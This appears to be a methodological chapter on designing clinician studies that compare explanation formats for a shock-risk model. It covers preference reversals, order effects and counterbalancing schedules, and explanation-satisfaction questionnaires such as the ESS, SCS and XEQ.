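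Hsee (1996) proposed an explanation in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*. Some qualities are easy to judge in isolation, but others are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a good grade was but not whether ten programs was a lot. Seeing both candidates made the difference in experience obvious, so the students gave experience more weight.

An experiment with CD players supports this account. One player held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003 per cent, while the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 per cent. People who saw both would pay more for the player with the better sound ($228 against $204), but people who saw only one would pay more for the larger player ($256 against $212). The researchers told other participants that distortion usually ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. Among these participants, those who saw only one player offered $222 for the one with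 better sound and $177 for the larger one, so the reversal disappeared.

Explanation formats also have qualities that are hard to judge without a comparison. The rule for the shock patient covers 8 per cent of patients, and few doctors could tell whether that is a lot, but they can see at once that the rule is short and easy to read. If they see it next to the attribution chart, they may notice that it does not show how much each input mattered. Doctors might therefore rate the rule higher when they see it alone than when they see it beside the chart. This prediction is based on experiments with salaries and consumer goods, not with explanations. If it holds, the developer could reduce the problem as the CD-player researchers did, by telling doctors the usual range of coverage for the model's rules.

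Whether people see options together or separately may affect their preferences more than the question they are asked. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* describes experiments in which people either chose between gambles or set a selling price for them. Their preferences depended on whether they judged the gambles separately or together, not on whether they chose or priced. The number of options can also matter, since adding a third option changed the reversals in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017). If the developer drops the rule after a pilot, it cannot assume that the doctors will compare the other two formats as they did before.

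Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either joint or separate evaluation is reliable. Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is usually better because it makes trade-offs visible. In one of their examples, a small dinnerware set had 24 pieces, all intact, and a larger set had the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. When each person saw only one set, people offered more for the smaller one.

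Still, people often compare several options when choosing, then use only the one they chose. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper who compares two pairs of loudspeakers and takes the ugly pair because it sounds slightly better. At home the shopper has nothing to compare the sound with, but the speakers are still ugly. A hospital doctor is in a similar position if the product shows only one format, so separate judgements come closer to how she will experience that format. Side-by-side judgements are more useful if she can switch between formats.

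Fully separate judgements require a different group of experts for each format, which would leave the shock study with four doctors per group. Showing the same doctors one format at a time is not enough because, as Hsee and colleagues note, people remember the earlier options and compare. The doctors on the shock panel will also have trained on all three formats before they rate any. A compromise is to leave more time between formats. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), clinicians completed a block of 20 cases with one format before moving on to the next, with breaks in between.

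### Rating after each case or at the end

The developer also has to decide whether to ask for ratings after each case or only at the end. Ratings after each case show where a format works. The counterfactual, for example, might do well on case 1 and badly on case 4, where the patient's blood pressure is always low. Asking after each case also produces more data, with 216 ratings from the shock panel instead of the 36 from asking once about each format at the end.

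Rating a format overall is a different judgement from rating it case by case, so the two can disagree. Suppose a doctor gives the counterfactual +1 on five cases and −2 on the sixth, because it suggested a blood pressure that nobody could survive. Her average is +0.5, but she may still rate the format −1 overall because she no longer trusts it. Her overall rating gives the sixth case more weight than the average does. If she is deciding whether to use the product, the overall rating may be the better guide, although it also depends on what she happens to remember.

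In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 participants to decide whether to admit ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19, and to rate their satisfaction, trust and understanding after each block of five. In the first block, participants saw a model's recommendation and risk score. In the second, they also saw an attribution chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones. Average ratings did not change significantly between the blocks, although 34 per cent of participants were more satisfied after the second block and 23 per cent were less satisfied. Because participants rated whole blocks, we can't tell which cases led them to change their ratings. The explanations also always came second, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

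### A study of 39 nurses and physicians

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of rating to compare attribution, counterfactual and rule-based explanations. They recruited staff by email from two American university health systems, in Wisconsin and Chicago, and offered a $50 gift card for finishing a survey that took 48 minutes on average. Sixty-two people started the survey. The analysis covers only the 39 who finished, who may have liked the explanations more than the 23 who gave up. The 39 were 21 nurses, 17 physicians (11 of them still in training) and one person who did not state a role.

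The model estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours, using 55 inputs that hospitals record over time. Brown and colleagues created five cases by taking real high-risk patients from the model's training data and altering some of their measurements to raise the risk further. A clinician on the research team checked that the altered cases were realistic.

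Before the first case, participants read a description of each format and saw an example. They therefore knew all three before they rated any, and could compare from the start. Each case then went as follows:

1. Participants learned that the model had flagged the patient as high-risk, and saw a table with 13 of the 55 inputs.
2. They listed, in order, the five inputs that they thought best indicated the danger.
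3. They saw the three explanations one at a time, in a random order for each case.
4. After each explanation they could revise their list. They also rated whether the explanation had increased their trust in the model's predictions, whether it had improved their understanding of the model, and whether they understood the explanation itself.

The ratings ran from −2 (disagree strongly) to +2 (agree strongly). After the fifth case, participants rated each format overall. They also said whether the format had influenced which inputs they considered important.

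| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust, per case | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased trust, at the end | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Improved understanding of the model, per case | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Improved understanding of the model, at the end | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Understood the explanation, per case | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Understood the explanation, at the end | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
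| Inputs re-ranked after an explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Felt influenced, at the end | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Attribution came first in every row. Brown and colleagues estimated the gaps with mixed-effects models, which account for some people giving higher ratings than others. After each case, attribution increased trust by 0.17 points more than counterfactuals and 0.21 points more than rules. Both gaps are statistically significant but small, equivalent to about one rating in five or six moving up by a single step.

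At the end, the trust gap was 0.24 points in both comparisons, slightly larger than during the cases but just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). The estimate was much less certain, with a standard error of 0.13 points instead of 0.06, because each person gave only three overall trust ratings, compared with 15 during the cases. The lack of significance therefore does not show that the preference had faded.

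Participants' reported understanding of rules did rise by the end, from 0.66 to 0.82, almost level with attribution. They may have got used to reading rules, or forgotten which ones had puzzled them.

The written comments were far more lopsided than the ratings. Of 24 comments on attribution, 15 were positive and five negative. Of 23 on counterfactuals, four were positive and 15 negative, and of 25 on rules, five were positive and 12 negative. Yet the average ratings of counterfactuals and rules were above zero on every question, so a developer who saw only the ratings would have thought counterfactuals modestly popular. Perhaps people with a complaint were more likely to comment, or perhaps participants found it easy to agree mildly with a favourable statement.

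Physicians' average rating of the importance of explanations rose from 1.50 before the cases to 1.89 afterwards, while nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that explanations help physicians more because nurses more often follow set protocols.

### Should attribution come first?

Brown and colleagues recommend attribution as the main format, with counterfactuals or rules as a supplement. One strength of their study is that it used explanations that working algorithms had produced for a model similar to one already in clinical use. In the closest earlier study of clinicians, the researchers had written the predictions and explanations by hand. Another strength is that Brown and colleagues measured how participants re-ranked the inputs, instead of relying entirely on what participants reported.

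The attribution display had an advantage over the other two formats because it showed every input they used, and often more. It included the five inputs with the largest scores, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule for the same patient. It contained 5.6 inputs on average, compared with 3.8 inputs in the counterfactuals and 3.8 conditions in the rules.

This matters most for the re-ranking. On average, participants re-ranked 0.81 inputs after an attribution explanation, 0.54 after a counterfactual and 0.68 after a rule. Dividing by the number of inputs or conditions in each explanation gives about 0.14 for attribution, 0.14 for counterfactuals and 0.18 for rules. This calculation is crude, because an explanation with twice as many inputs need not cause twice as many changes. But it shows that attribution's lead could come from displaying more information.

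The order of the explanations also makes the formats harder to compare. Participants started each revision from the list they had left after the previous explanation, so they had less to change after later ones. Brown and colleagues did find fewer changes after later explanations within a case, and fewer in cases 2 to 5 than in case 1. Random ordering gave every format an equal chance of coming first, and the statistical model adjusted for position.

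Neither step fully solves the problem, because what an explanation can add depends on which one came before it. Suppose a nurse adds to her list any important input she had overlooked. If she reads the rule first, the attribution chart can still show her inputs that the rule left out, but if she reads the chart first, the rule shows her no new ones. Restoring the original list before each explanation would reduce this problem, though she would still remember what she had read. A cleaner check would use only the first explanation in each case, which would leave about 65 observations per format.

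The task also suited attribution, because participants had to list the most important inputs and an attribution chart already picks these out. A question about how to stop the alarm would have favoured the counterfactual. The study had no correct list of inputs, so a change in a participant's list was not necessarily an improvement.

All five patients were high-risk, and participants knew that the model had flagged them. The study therefore cannot show which format works best when the model predicts a low risk or raises a false alarm. Brown and colleagues warn that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the model is wrong.

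They acknowledge several other limitations:

- They used one algorithm per format, with its default settings, and tested one model on one task. In reply, they say that they inspected the explanations for face validity. That makes obvious nonsense unlikely, but it does not establish that the explanations were faithful to the model.
- Reactions may depend on how an explanation looks. They used the standard visual style for each format, which is realistic but leaves the style mixed up with the format. Attributions and counterfactuals appeared as graphs, and rules as text.
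- Most of the measures were self-reported, and such reports do not always match objective measures.
- The 39 participants came from two academic centres. Brown and colleagues reply that this is one of the largest groups of clinicians in such a study. A larger group makes chance a less likely explanation, but does not remove the advantages of the attribution display.

The preference for short explanations partly answers the complaint about extra inputs. Thirty of the 39 participants said that they would rather see the few most important inputs than all of them, so they did not simply want as much information as possible. But they were turning down a chart of every input, so their choice is only weak evidence about the difference between 5.6 inputs and 3.8.

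Other studies give attribution mixed support. The heart specialists in Haas's study also preferred it, though there, too, the chart showed more inputs than the rule. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, clinicians compared three visual explanations of a model that predicts which patients will need a breathing tube, and found a heatmap of attribution scores the most useful. The researchers stress the importance of design. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes conflicting results from earlier performance tests. Rules helped people predict a model's output more precisely and with less effort in some tasks, but broader studies favoured attribution.

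Counterfactuals have also scored higher than attribution. The largest study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to one of three explanation methods for medical images. Those who saw counterfactuals reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw either of two attribution methods. Each person saw and judged only one method, which could be one reason for the different result. But the participants were also not experts, and an altered image may be much easier to understand than a set of altered measurements.

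The best of three formats may also not be the best available. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before surgery with help from an AI system. They accepted its advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with attribution scores or no explanation. This suggests that clinicians want something that attribution scores don't provide, although accepting more advice is only good if the advice is right.

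Brown's evidence therefore supports attribution as a sensible default for alarms of this kind, though clinicians may have preferred it for its fuller display rather than for the format itself.

Developers may not need to pick only one format. Eighteen of Brown's 39 participants wanted to see several formats together. The paper's introduction describes this as a general preference, although 18 is slightly less than half. Seven of the 18 wanted all three formats. Counterfactuals appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations, despite the negative comments about them. Attribution also appeared in 15, and rules in 13. Eight of Haas's 15 specialists also favoured combining formats. One suggested showing the attribution chart by default and opening the counterfactuals with a click.

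### What to ask the shock panel

The developer of the shock model can collect most of these answers from the same twelve doctors. The doctors rate each format from −2 to +2 after every case, because the ratings show where a format fails. If they also rank the inputs, the software restores their original list before each new format.

After the sixth case, each doctor gives every format an overall rating and ranks the three formats together with "no explanation". The developer then asks which format the doctor would keep, and accepts "none" or "more than one" as an answer. Finally, each doctor thinks aloud while reading the explanations for a seventh patient. Ratings for this case do not count, but the doctor's comments may help the developer understand why the overall ratings and the per-case averages disagree, if they do.

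## Order effects and how to balance them

Each doctor on the shock panel reads three explanations in a row for one patient and then moves on to the next patient. Her rating of a format can therefore depend on what she has already read. Researchers call this an order effect, and it can arise in at least five ways.

### How order changes a rating

People get better at a task with practice, whatever explanation they see. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared users' errors in a practice round with their errors in a later test. Average error fell by 14.5 per cent in the group with useful explanations and by 11.3 per cent in the group with none. In a study that always showed the explanation second, the improvement from practice would have looked like an effect of the explanation.

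Fatigue pulls the other way. By her eighteenth explanation a doctor may be skimming, which hurts the formats that take longest to read.

Practice and fatigue depend only on how far the doctor has got, while the other three mechanisms depend on what she saw earlier. One is contrast, where a rule may look crude straight after a detailed chart but acceptable after a confusing counterfactual. Another is anchoring, where an early impression influences later judgements. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early information gets too much weight and a recency effect when late information does.

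The last mechanism is learning the case. After the attribution chart has drawn the doctor's attention to lactate, she already has a view of the patient when she reads the counterfactual. This may make the counterfactual easier to follow, or she may rate it lower because it adds little, as later explanations seemed to do in Brown's study.

### First impressions of the model

Most experiments on order in explained AI systems have varied when people see the model's mistakes, rather than which format they see first. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people the same 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a label and a highlighted region explaining the label. Half the participants saw the 19 correctly labeled pictures first, and the other half saw the 21 mislabeled ones first. About half of all participants had at least a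 year of university coursework in entomology, and the rest knew little about insects.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures. Order changed average trust among people with training but not among novices, who trusted the system either way, probably because they couldn't spot its errors.

This result is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks, because even someone who kept a perfect running tally would have seen an average accuracy over the eight ratings of about 80 per cent if the right labels came first and about 17 per cent if the wrong ones did. The final estimates are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 pictures. The trained participants who had started with right labels still gave significantly higher estimates of the system's accuracy than those who had started with wrong ones. Only eight of the 27 who started with wrong labels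 said that their trust had risen, although the system was making no mistakes by the end.

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a second experiment, in which 110 students used a video-search tool to check whether cooks were following a set of kitchen rules. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more errors, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at, and reported using the explanations less. Only half the students were given explanations, and these did not remove the effect of order on errors.

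Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, doubted that these results would apply to people who correct a model's explanations, because the students chose what to inspect and could not correct anything. They ran two larger experiments in which participants checked whether a box, presented as a model's explanation, enclosed the face in a blurred photograph. In the first, 359 people judged 40 photographs. The model was right 60 per cent of the time overall, and its accuracy either rose from 40 to 80 per cent halfway through, fell from 80 to 40, or stayed at 60.

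Ratings of accuracy and trust on a seven-point scale hardly differed between the three groups, at 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11. Behaviour differed slightly. On difficult photographs with a misplaced box, people who had seen most of the errors early gave answers that overlapped with the model's box by 19 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in the other groups. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and heard between sessions that the model had been updated. The accuracy they saw in the first session did not significantly affect how much they agreed with the model or how they rated it in the second.

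The two sets of results can be reconciled by looking at how each study ordered the model's errors. Nourani's insect study put every error at one end of the sequence, while Pesenti's model never had a long run of correct or incorrect outputs. Doctors on the shock panel, like the trained entomologists, can recognise a bad output, so the developer should not open with a run of errors or a run of successes. The six cases already alternate the two, so this requires no extra work.

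### Does the order of the explanations matter?

There is less evidence on this, and it mostly points to small effects. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 64 people rated seven charts without LLM text and then the same charts with it, while another 64 did the reverse. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.46 points in the first group but by only 0.25 in the second.

Practice alone could explain the gap. If the text adds 0.35 points and a second look at the charts adds 0.10, people who saw the text second would show a gain of 0.45 and the others a gain of 0.25. But people who read the text first may also have remembered it when they rated the charts alone, which would have raised those ratings and hidden part of the text's benefit. The two gains are not enough to tell which of these happened.

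In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 971 students either generic or varied explanations for each of two exercises. Students who saw generic explanations first and varied ones second rated the explanations' helpfulness at 3.64 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for those who saw them in the reverse order. Ratings did not differ significantly among the four groups. However, students gave a single rating at the end for everything they had read, which is not a sensitive way to detect an order effect. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports that the order of two explanations of the same item did not significantly affect how people revised their decisions.

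None of these studies had a panel of specialists rate three formats on one patient, the design in which learning the case should matter most. Balancing the order takes little effort, so the developer has little reason to rely on the effect being small.

### Balancing three formats, and four

Counterbalancing means giving different orders to different people, or on different cases, so that no format always has the best place. Three formats can appear in six orders:

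ABC, BCA, CAB, ACB, BAC, CBA

The first three orders form a Latin square, in which every format appears once in each row and once in each position. This balances the effects of practice and fatigue, but not which format follows which, because B directly follows A twice and A never directly follows B. If the chart makes the next format look poor, this affects only the counterfactual.

Adding the other three orders fixes this. The neighbouring pairs are:

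| Order | Pairs |
|---|---|
| ABC | A then B, B then C |
| BCA | B then C, C then A |
| CAB | C then A, A then B |
| ACB | A then C, C then B |
| BAC | B then A, A then C |
| CBA | C then B, B then A |

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) used all six orders of decision trees, attributions and written explanations, with five participants per order. Across the six orders, each type of explanation directly follows each of the others twice.

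Suppose the developer adds the placebic sentence as a fourth format, D. There are now 24 possible orders, but four are enough:

ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB

Each format appears once in each position, and each of the 12 possible neighbouring pairs occurs once. This is a Williams square, named after the statistician who published the method in 1949 in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*. For an even number of formats, numbered 1 to *n*, the first row is 1, 2, *n*, 3, *n* − 1 and so on. Each later row adds 1 to every entry in the row above, going back to 1 after *n*. An odd number of formats needs two squares, so three formats require six orders, while four formats require only four. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, part of an online statistics course, gives further examples.

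### A schedule for twelve doctors

With six orders and six cases, each doctor can see every order once. The developer also needs each order to appear equally often on each case. Otherwise, one format might come first mostly on the easy patients. A 6 by 6 Latin square does both. The one below puts the six orders into a Williams square from the documentation for SAS, the statistics software. The developer assigns two doctors to each row at random.

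| Doctors | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | ABC | BCA | CBA | CAB | BAC | ACB |
| 2 and 8 | BCA | CAB | ABC | ACB | CBA | BAC |
| 3 and 9 | CAB | ACB | BCA | BAC | ABC | CBA |
| 4 and 10 | ACB | BAC | CAB | CBA | BCA | ABC |
| 5 and 11 | BAC | CBA | ACB | ABC | CAB | BCA |
| 6 and 12 | CBA | ABC | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB |

Every order appears twice in each column, so each format comes first four times on each case. That produces the 24 first decisions per format that the developer wanted.

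If every doctor also went from case 1 to case 6, tiredness would mostly affect the later cases, especially case 6. Doctors 1 to 6 therefore take the cases in that order and doctors 7 to 12 take them in reverse, so every case has the same average position in the session. Half the panel starts with a right output and half with a wrong one, so that first impressions of the model are not all biased in the same direction.

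### What balancing leaves behind

Balancing cancels position effects if practice and fatigue affect all the formats equally. Carry-over, the influence of one format on the rating of the next, cancels only if it is the same for every format. *Disadvantages*, another page of the Penn State course, makes this point about crossover trials, the medical name for within-person designs.

The size of the problem is easy to work out for the six orders. Format A comes first in two of them, straight after B in two and straight after C in two. A third of its ratings therefore include whatever B leaves behind, and a third include whatever C leaves behind. The same goes for B, with A in place of B. When the developer subtracts one average from the other, C's influence drops out:

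measured gap (A − B) = true gap + (carry-over from B − carry-over from A) / 3

Suppose doctors would rate the chart 0.6 and the counterfactual 0.4 if they saw each one fresh (invented figures). What they learn about the patient from the chart adds 0.3 to their next rating, while the other two formats don't affect the rating that follows. The counterfactual's average rises to 0.5, and the measured gap is 0.1 instead of 0.2. If the chart instead lowers the next rating by 0.3, the gap grows to 0.3. Recruiting more doctors would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

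The formula assumes that only the format shown just before has an effect. This is the usual assumption in Penn State's course, and it is reasonable for a drug that leaves the body. But a doctor who learned from the chart that lactate mattered will still know it two explanations later. The chart comes at some point before the counterfactual in three of the six orders, so the counterfactual would gain 0.15 and the measured gap would shrink to 0.05.

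A statistical model can estimate carry-over and subtract it, because each format sometimes comes first and sometimes follows each of the others. With only two formats, in the orders AB and BA, a model cannot do this without further assumptions. Penn State's course recommends preventing unequal carry-over through the design rather than correcting for it afterwards.

### Other designs and what they cost

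Four alternatives reduce carry-over, and each one uses up something that a panel of twelve has little of.

| Design | Ratings per format | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every format on every case | 72 | Carry-over within each case |
| One format per case | 24 | No comparison on the same patient |
| Separate groups | 24, from four doctors | Differences between doctors look like differences between formats |
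| Sessions days apart | 72 | Three appointments; doctors may remember the patients |
| First exposures only | 24 | Two-thirds of the ratings go unused |

If each doctor sees each case in only one format, she can't learn about the patient from another format. The developer could give a doctor format A on one of the three matched pairs of cases, B on another and C on the third. Two doctors would get each of the six possible assignments. The developer would still get 24 decisions per format, as many as in the main plan, but only 72 total ratings instead of 216. Contrast and anchoring could still carry over from one patient to the next.

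Using a separate group for each format prevents carry-over between formats, provided each group trains only on its own format. But if one doctor in a group of four rates everything a point higher than her colleagues, the group's average rises by 0.25, which is more than either of the gaps Brown's team found between attribution and the other formats in the trust ratings given after each case.

*Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986) concluded that carry-over must be substantial before separate groups become the better choice, and that this much carry-over is unlikely in many situations. However, the paper was about treatments for chronic disease, and a doctor who has read an explanation cannot return to her earlier state the way a patient can after a treatment.

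The same objection applies to gaps between sessions. Drug researchers often wait five or more of the drug's half-lives between treatments, but learning has no half-life, and Penn State's course uses educational tests as its example of an effect that may be permanent. A gap should reduce fatigue and weaken contrast. It will do less to make doctors forget a memorable patient, so each session would ideally use new patients. Twelve intensive-care doctors would also have to find time for three appointments, and every missed appointment would leave the schedule incomplete.

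*ReLay* (2026) compared fixed summaries of medical research with an interactive version. Its researchers worried that talking to an LLM would teach people skills they could then use on the fixed summaries, so they always showed the fixed summaries first and separated batches by a median of three days. This order protects the fixed condition from carry-over, but the study cannot separate the benefit of interaction from the effects of practice and fatigue. A fixed order makes sense when researchers are confident that carry-over runs in one direction, which they cannot be when comparing three explanation formats.

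Analysing only first exposures is the easiest option because it needs no change to the study. For the shock panel, this would mean keeping each doctor's first rating on each case. That removes carry-over within a case but not from earlier cases. A stricter version would keep only each doctor's first rating in the study, leaving four ratings per format.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* shows how much precision such an analysis can lose. When its researchers used only the first half of each person's ratings, the effect of LLM text on perceived understanding stayed at 0.35 points, but the effect on trust fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This analysis compared different people, and its standard error was about three times as large. The researchers attribute the weaker trust result to the lost precision. Contrast could also explain it, since people may trust an explained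 chart more mainly when they can compare it with an unexplained one.

For the shock study, the full schedule with a planned check on first exposures seems the best of these options. It compares the formats within each doctor, and the doctors make their treatment decisions before seeing the second format anyway.

### Testing for order effects

To look for a position effect, the developer averages the doctors' ratings separately for first, second and third place. Each place has 72 ratings, 24 for each format, so differences in quality between the formats cancel out. A steady rise across the three averages suggests practice, and a steady fall suggests fatigue.

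Checking for carry-over requires comparing ratings of the same format in the same position after different formats. The rule comes second in two orders, ACB and BCA, and each doctor sees both once. If the rule averaged 0.1 after the chart and 0.5 after the counterfactual (invented figures), the chart might be making the rule look crude. But each average would rest on only 12 ratings, and if the difference between a doctor's two ratings typically varied by 1.2 points from doctor to doctor, the 95 per cent interval around the 0.4-point difference would run from about −0.4 to 1.2. A mixed-effects model that includes the format, its position, the preceding format, the case and the doctor would use the data more fully, but its estimates would still rest on only 12 doctors.

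*ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a programming tool with 16 participants, found no significant difference between first and second sessions on any of five measures. Its researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out learning or carry-over. With twelve doctors, a simple test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a position effect only if the effect were nearly as large as the standard deviation of the doctors' individual changes.

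Testing for carry-over before choosing the analysis raises the false-positive rate above the nominal 5 per cent. In this two-stage procedure, researchers analyse all the data if the test finds nothing and only first exposures if it finds something. The test and the first-exposure comparison share data, so the chance results that trigger the switch to first exposures also tend to make the first-exposure difference look large. Researchers used the procedure in drug trials for years before Peter Freeman exposed its flaws in 1989. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, found it still in use more than 30 years later and used a simulation to show again why it is unacceptable. The developer should name the main analysis before collecting any ratings, and report the first-exposure result beside it whatever the carry-over test shows.

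## What satisfaction questionnaires ask and how they are scored

The developer of the shock model can learn from a single rating between −2 and +2 how much a doctor liked a format, but not what she liked about it. Many studies therefore use a published questionnaire, in which people rate how much they agree with each of a list of statements, usually on a five-point scale. Researchers have written at least three specifically for explanations of AI systems.

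### Eight statements about an explanation

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the AI system or process explained to them. Its Explanation Satisfaction Scale (ESS) has eight statements, which users rate from 5 ("I agree strongly") to 1 ("I disagree strongly").

| ESS item, paraphrased | What the item is about |
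|---|---|
| 1. I understand how the tool works | The user's grasp of the model |
| 2. The explanation is satisfying | The explanation |
| 3. It has enough detail | The explanation |
| 4. It seems complete | The explanation |
| 5. It tells me how to use the tool | Operating the tool |
| 6. It helps with my goals | The user's goals |
| 7. It shows how accurate the tool is | The model |
| 8. It helps me judge when to trust the tool and when not to | The user's reliance on the model |

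The draft had a ninth item, stating that the explanation contained irrelevant details. It was the only item where agreement counted against the explanation, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it because many reviewers found it confusing. As a result, no ESS item directly penalises an explanation for being too long. A doctor who thinks the attribution chart lists too many inputs can only show this indirectly, for example by rating it less satisfying.

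The same paper contains a "goodness checklist" of seven yes-or-no items, nearly all of which match an ESS item. The two differ mainly in that users complete the ESS after working with the system, while researchers or domain experts who did not build the system complete the checklist by examining the explanation itself. The only ESS item without a counterpart in the checklist is the one about the user's goals, which makes sense because an outside judge has no task to finish. Some checklist items, such as whether the explanation is satisfying, call for a personal reaction, although Hoffman and colleagues describe the checklist as covering properties of the explanation.

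*Position* (Dodge and Burnett, 2020) argues that researchers rely too much on users' satisfaction, because a user sees only a few of the explanations a system can produce. Its example is a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and justifies each prediction by counting similar people in its training data. One explanation for the prediction "likely to reoffend" was that 93 of 151 similar people had reoffended. Another explanation for the same prediction was that only 2 of 8 had. Users who saw the first would probably be much more satisfied than those who saw the second, although the same template produced both. Dodge and Burnett generated explanations for a whole test set, which showed how often an explanation contradicted the prediction it was meant to support.

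Dodge and Burnett concede that methods for judging goodness are still crude. A template that mentioned only the similar people who reoffended would never contradict itself, but it would hide part of the evidence. They think most people would call it worse, but say nobody can yet measure how much worse. The developer of the shock model could still use their approach by running all three formats on every test patient. The three outside doctors who rated the cases' difficulty could then complete the checklist for a sample of the results.

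### Ten statements modelled on a usability test

In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) based their System Causability Scale (SCS) on the System Usability Scale, a 1986 questionnaire with ten items about software. "Causability" is their term for how well an explanation gives a person causal understanding in a particular setting. To illustrate the scale, a doctor at an Ottawa hospital used it to rate the Framingham risk tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from age, cholesterol, blood pressure and a few other inputs.

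| SCS item, paraphrased | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|
| 1. The data covered the relevant known causes precisely enough | 3 |
| 2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| 3. I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| 4. I needed no help to understand them | 5 |
| 5. They helped me understand causality | 5 |
| 6. I could use them with what I already know | 3 |
| 7. I found no inconsistencies between them | 5 |
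| 8. Most people would quickly learn to understand them | 3 |
| 9. I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| 10. They arrived promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, in this case 43/50 = 0.86.

These items cover even more topics than the ESS. Item 1 is about the data, items 3 and 10 are about the interface, and item 8 requires the doctor to guess how other people would cope. Item 5 is risky for the shock study because a doctor who mistakes the "+27" beside lactate for a medical cause would probably agree strongly that the chart helped her understand causality, so her misunderstanding would raise the chart's score.

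### Eighteen statements about an interaction

Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, wanted to measure a whole exchange between a person and an explaining system. In their example, a rejected loan applicant asks in turn why they were rejected, what would help next time, how the bank calculated a risk score, and what someone in a similar position did to get approved. They call each answer a "single-shot" explanation and the whole conversation a "multi-shot" one.

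The researchers started with 33 items from the ESS, the goodness checklist, the SCS and a trust questionnaire, and added seven of their own about interaction. After merging similar items and asking 13 specialists in explainable AI which were relevant, they kept 18.

| Dimension | What it is meant to capture | Items, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Learning (4 items) | Gaining knowledge or competence | Information was clear; I understand better how the system works; I know how reliable it is; I came to trust it |
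| Utility (6) | Help with the task | I could complete my task; I made better-informed decisions; I am confident about using the system; there was enough detail; the information suited my role; I could understand it in my role |
| Fulfilment (5) | Meeting the aims of the explanation | It matched my expectations; the presentation suited me; it was satisfying; it showed that the system performs well; it answered all my questions |
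| Engagement (3) | Quality of the interaction | Explanations were consistent; they came promptly; the experience progressed sensibly |

The research team sorted the items into dimensions by consensus, and some of the choices are debatable. Trust counts as learning, so a doctor who comes to trust a bad model gets a higher "learning" score. One fulfilment item gives a higher score if the explanation shows that the system performs well. In case 2 of the shock study, where a seizure had raised the patient's lactate, a good explanation might help the doctor realise that the alarm was false, but she should then give it a low mark on that item. The ESS avoids this problem by asking whether the explanation shows *how accurate* the tool is, so an explanation that reveals poor accuracy can also score well.

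The ESS fits a single static explanation best, although its items need some changes. The SCS suits an interface with adjustable detail and several explanations to compare, since items 3 and 7 make little sense for one printed chart. The XEQ scale suits a conversation or a dashboard that people explore. Unlike the SCS, its final version has no item about adjusting the level of detail, because the items on that subject were dropped during selection. The developer could use the XEQ scale later, on a prototype that shows the attribution chart and lets doctors open the counterfactual with a click.

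### One patient, but questions about the whole system

Six of the eight ESS items refer to how the tool works. After case 1, a doctor has seen an explanation of only one patient's output, so she has little basis for saying how the model works in general. If she reads the items literally, she will mark down even an excellent chart, while a colleague who likes the chart just as much may answer as though the items were about this patient and give it full marks.

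The accuracy item could favour the rule because doctors may misread its figure of 96 per cent. This is the share of matching patients for whom the model sounds the alarm, but a doctor could take it for the share who go into shock and give the rule top marks for showing how accurate the model is. The attribution chart and the counterfactual contain nothing about how often the model is right.

The developer could rewrite two items so that they fit what the doctor has just seen:

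| Original item, paraphrased | Rewritten item |
|---|---|
| I understand how the tool works | From this explanation, I understand why the model gave this output for this patient. |
| It helps me judge when to trust the tool and when not to | This explanation helps me judge whether to rely on the model's output for this patient. |

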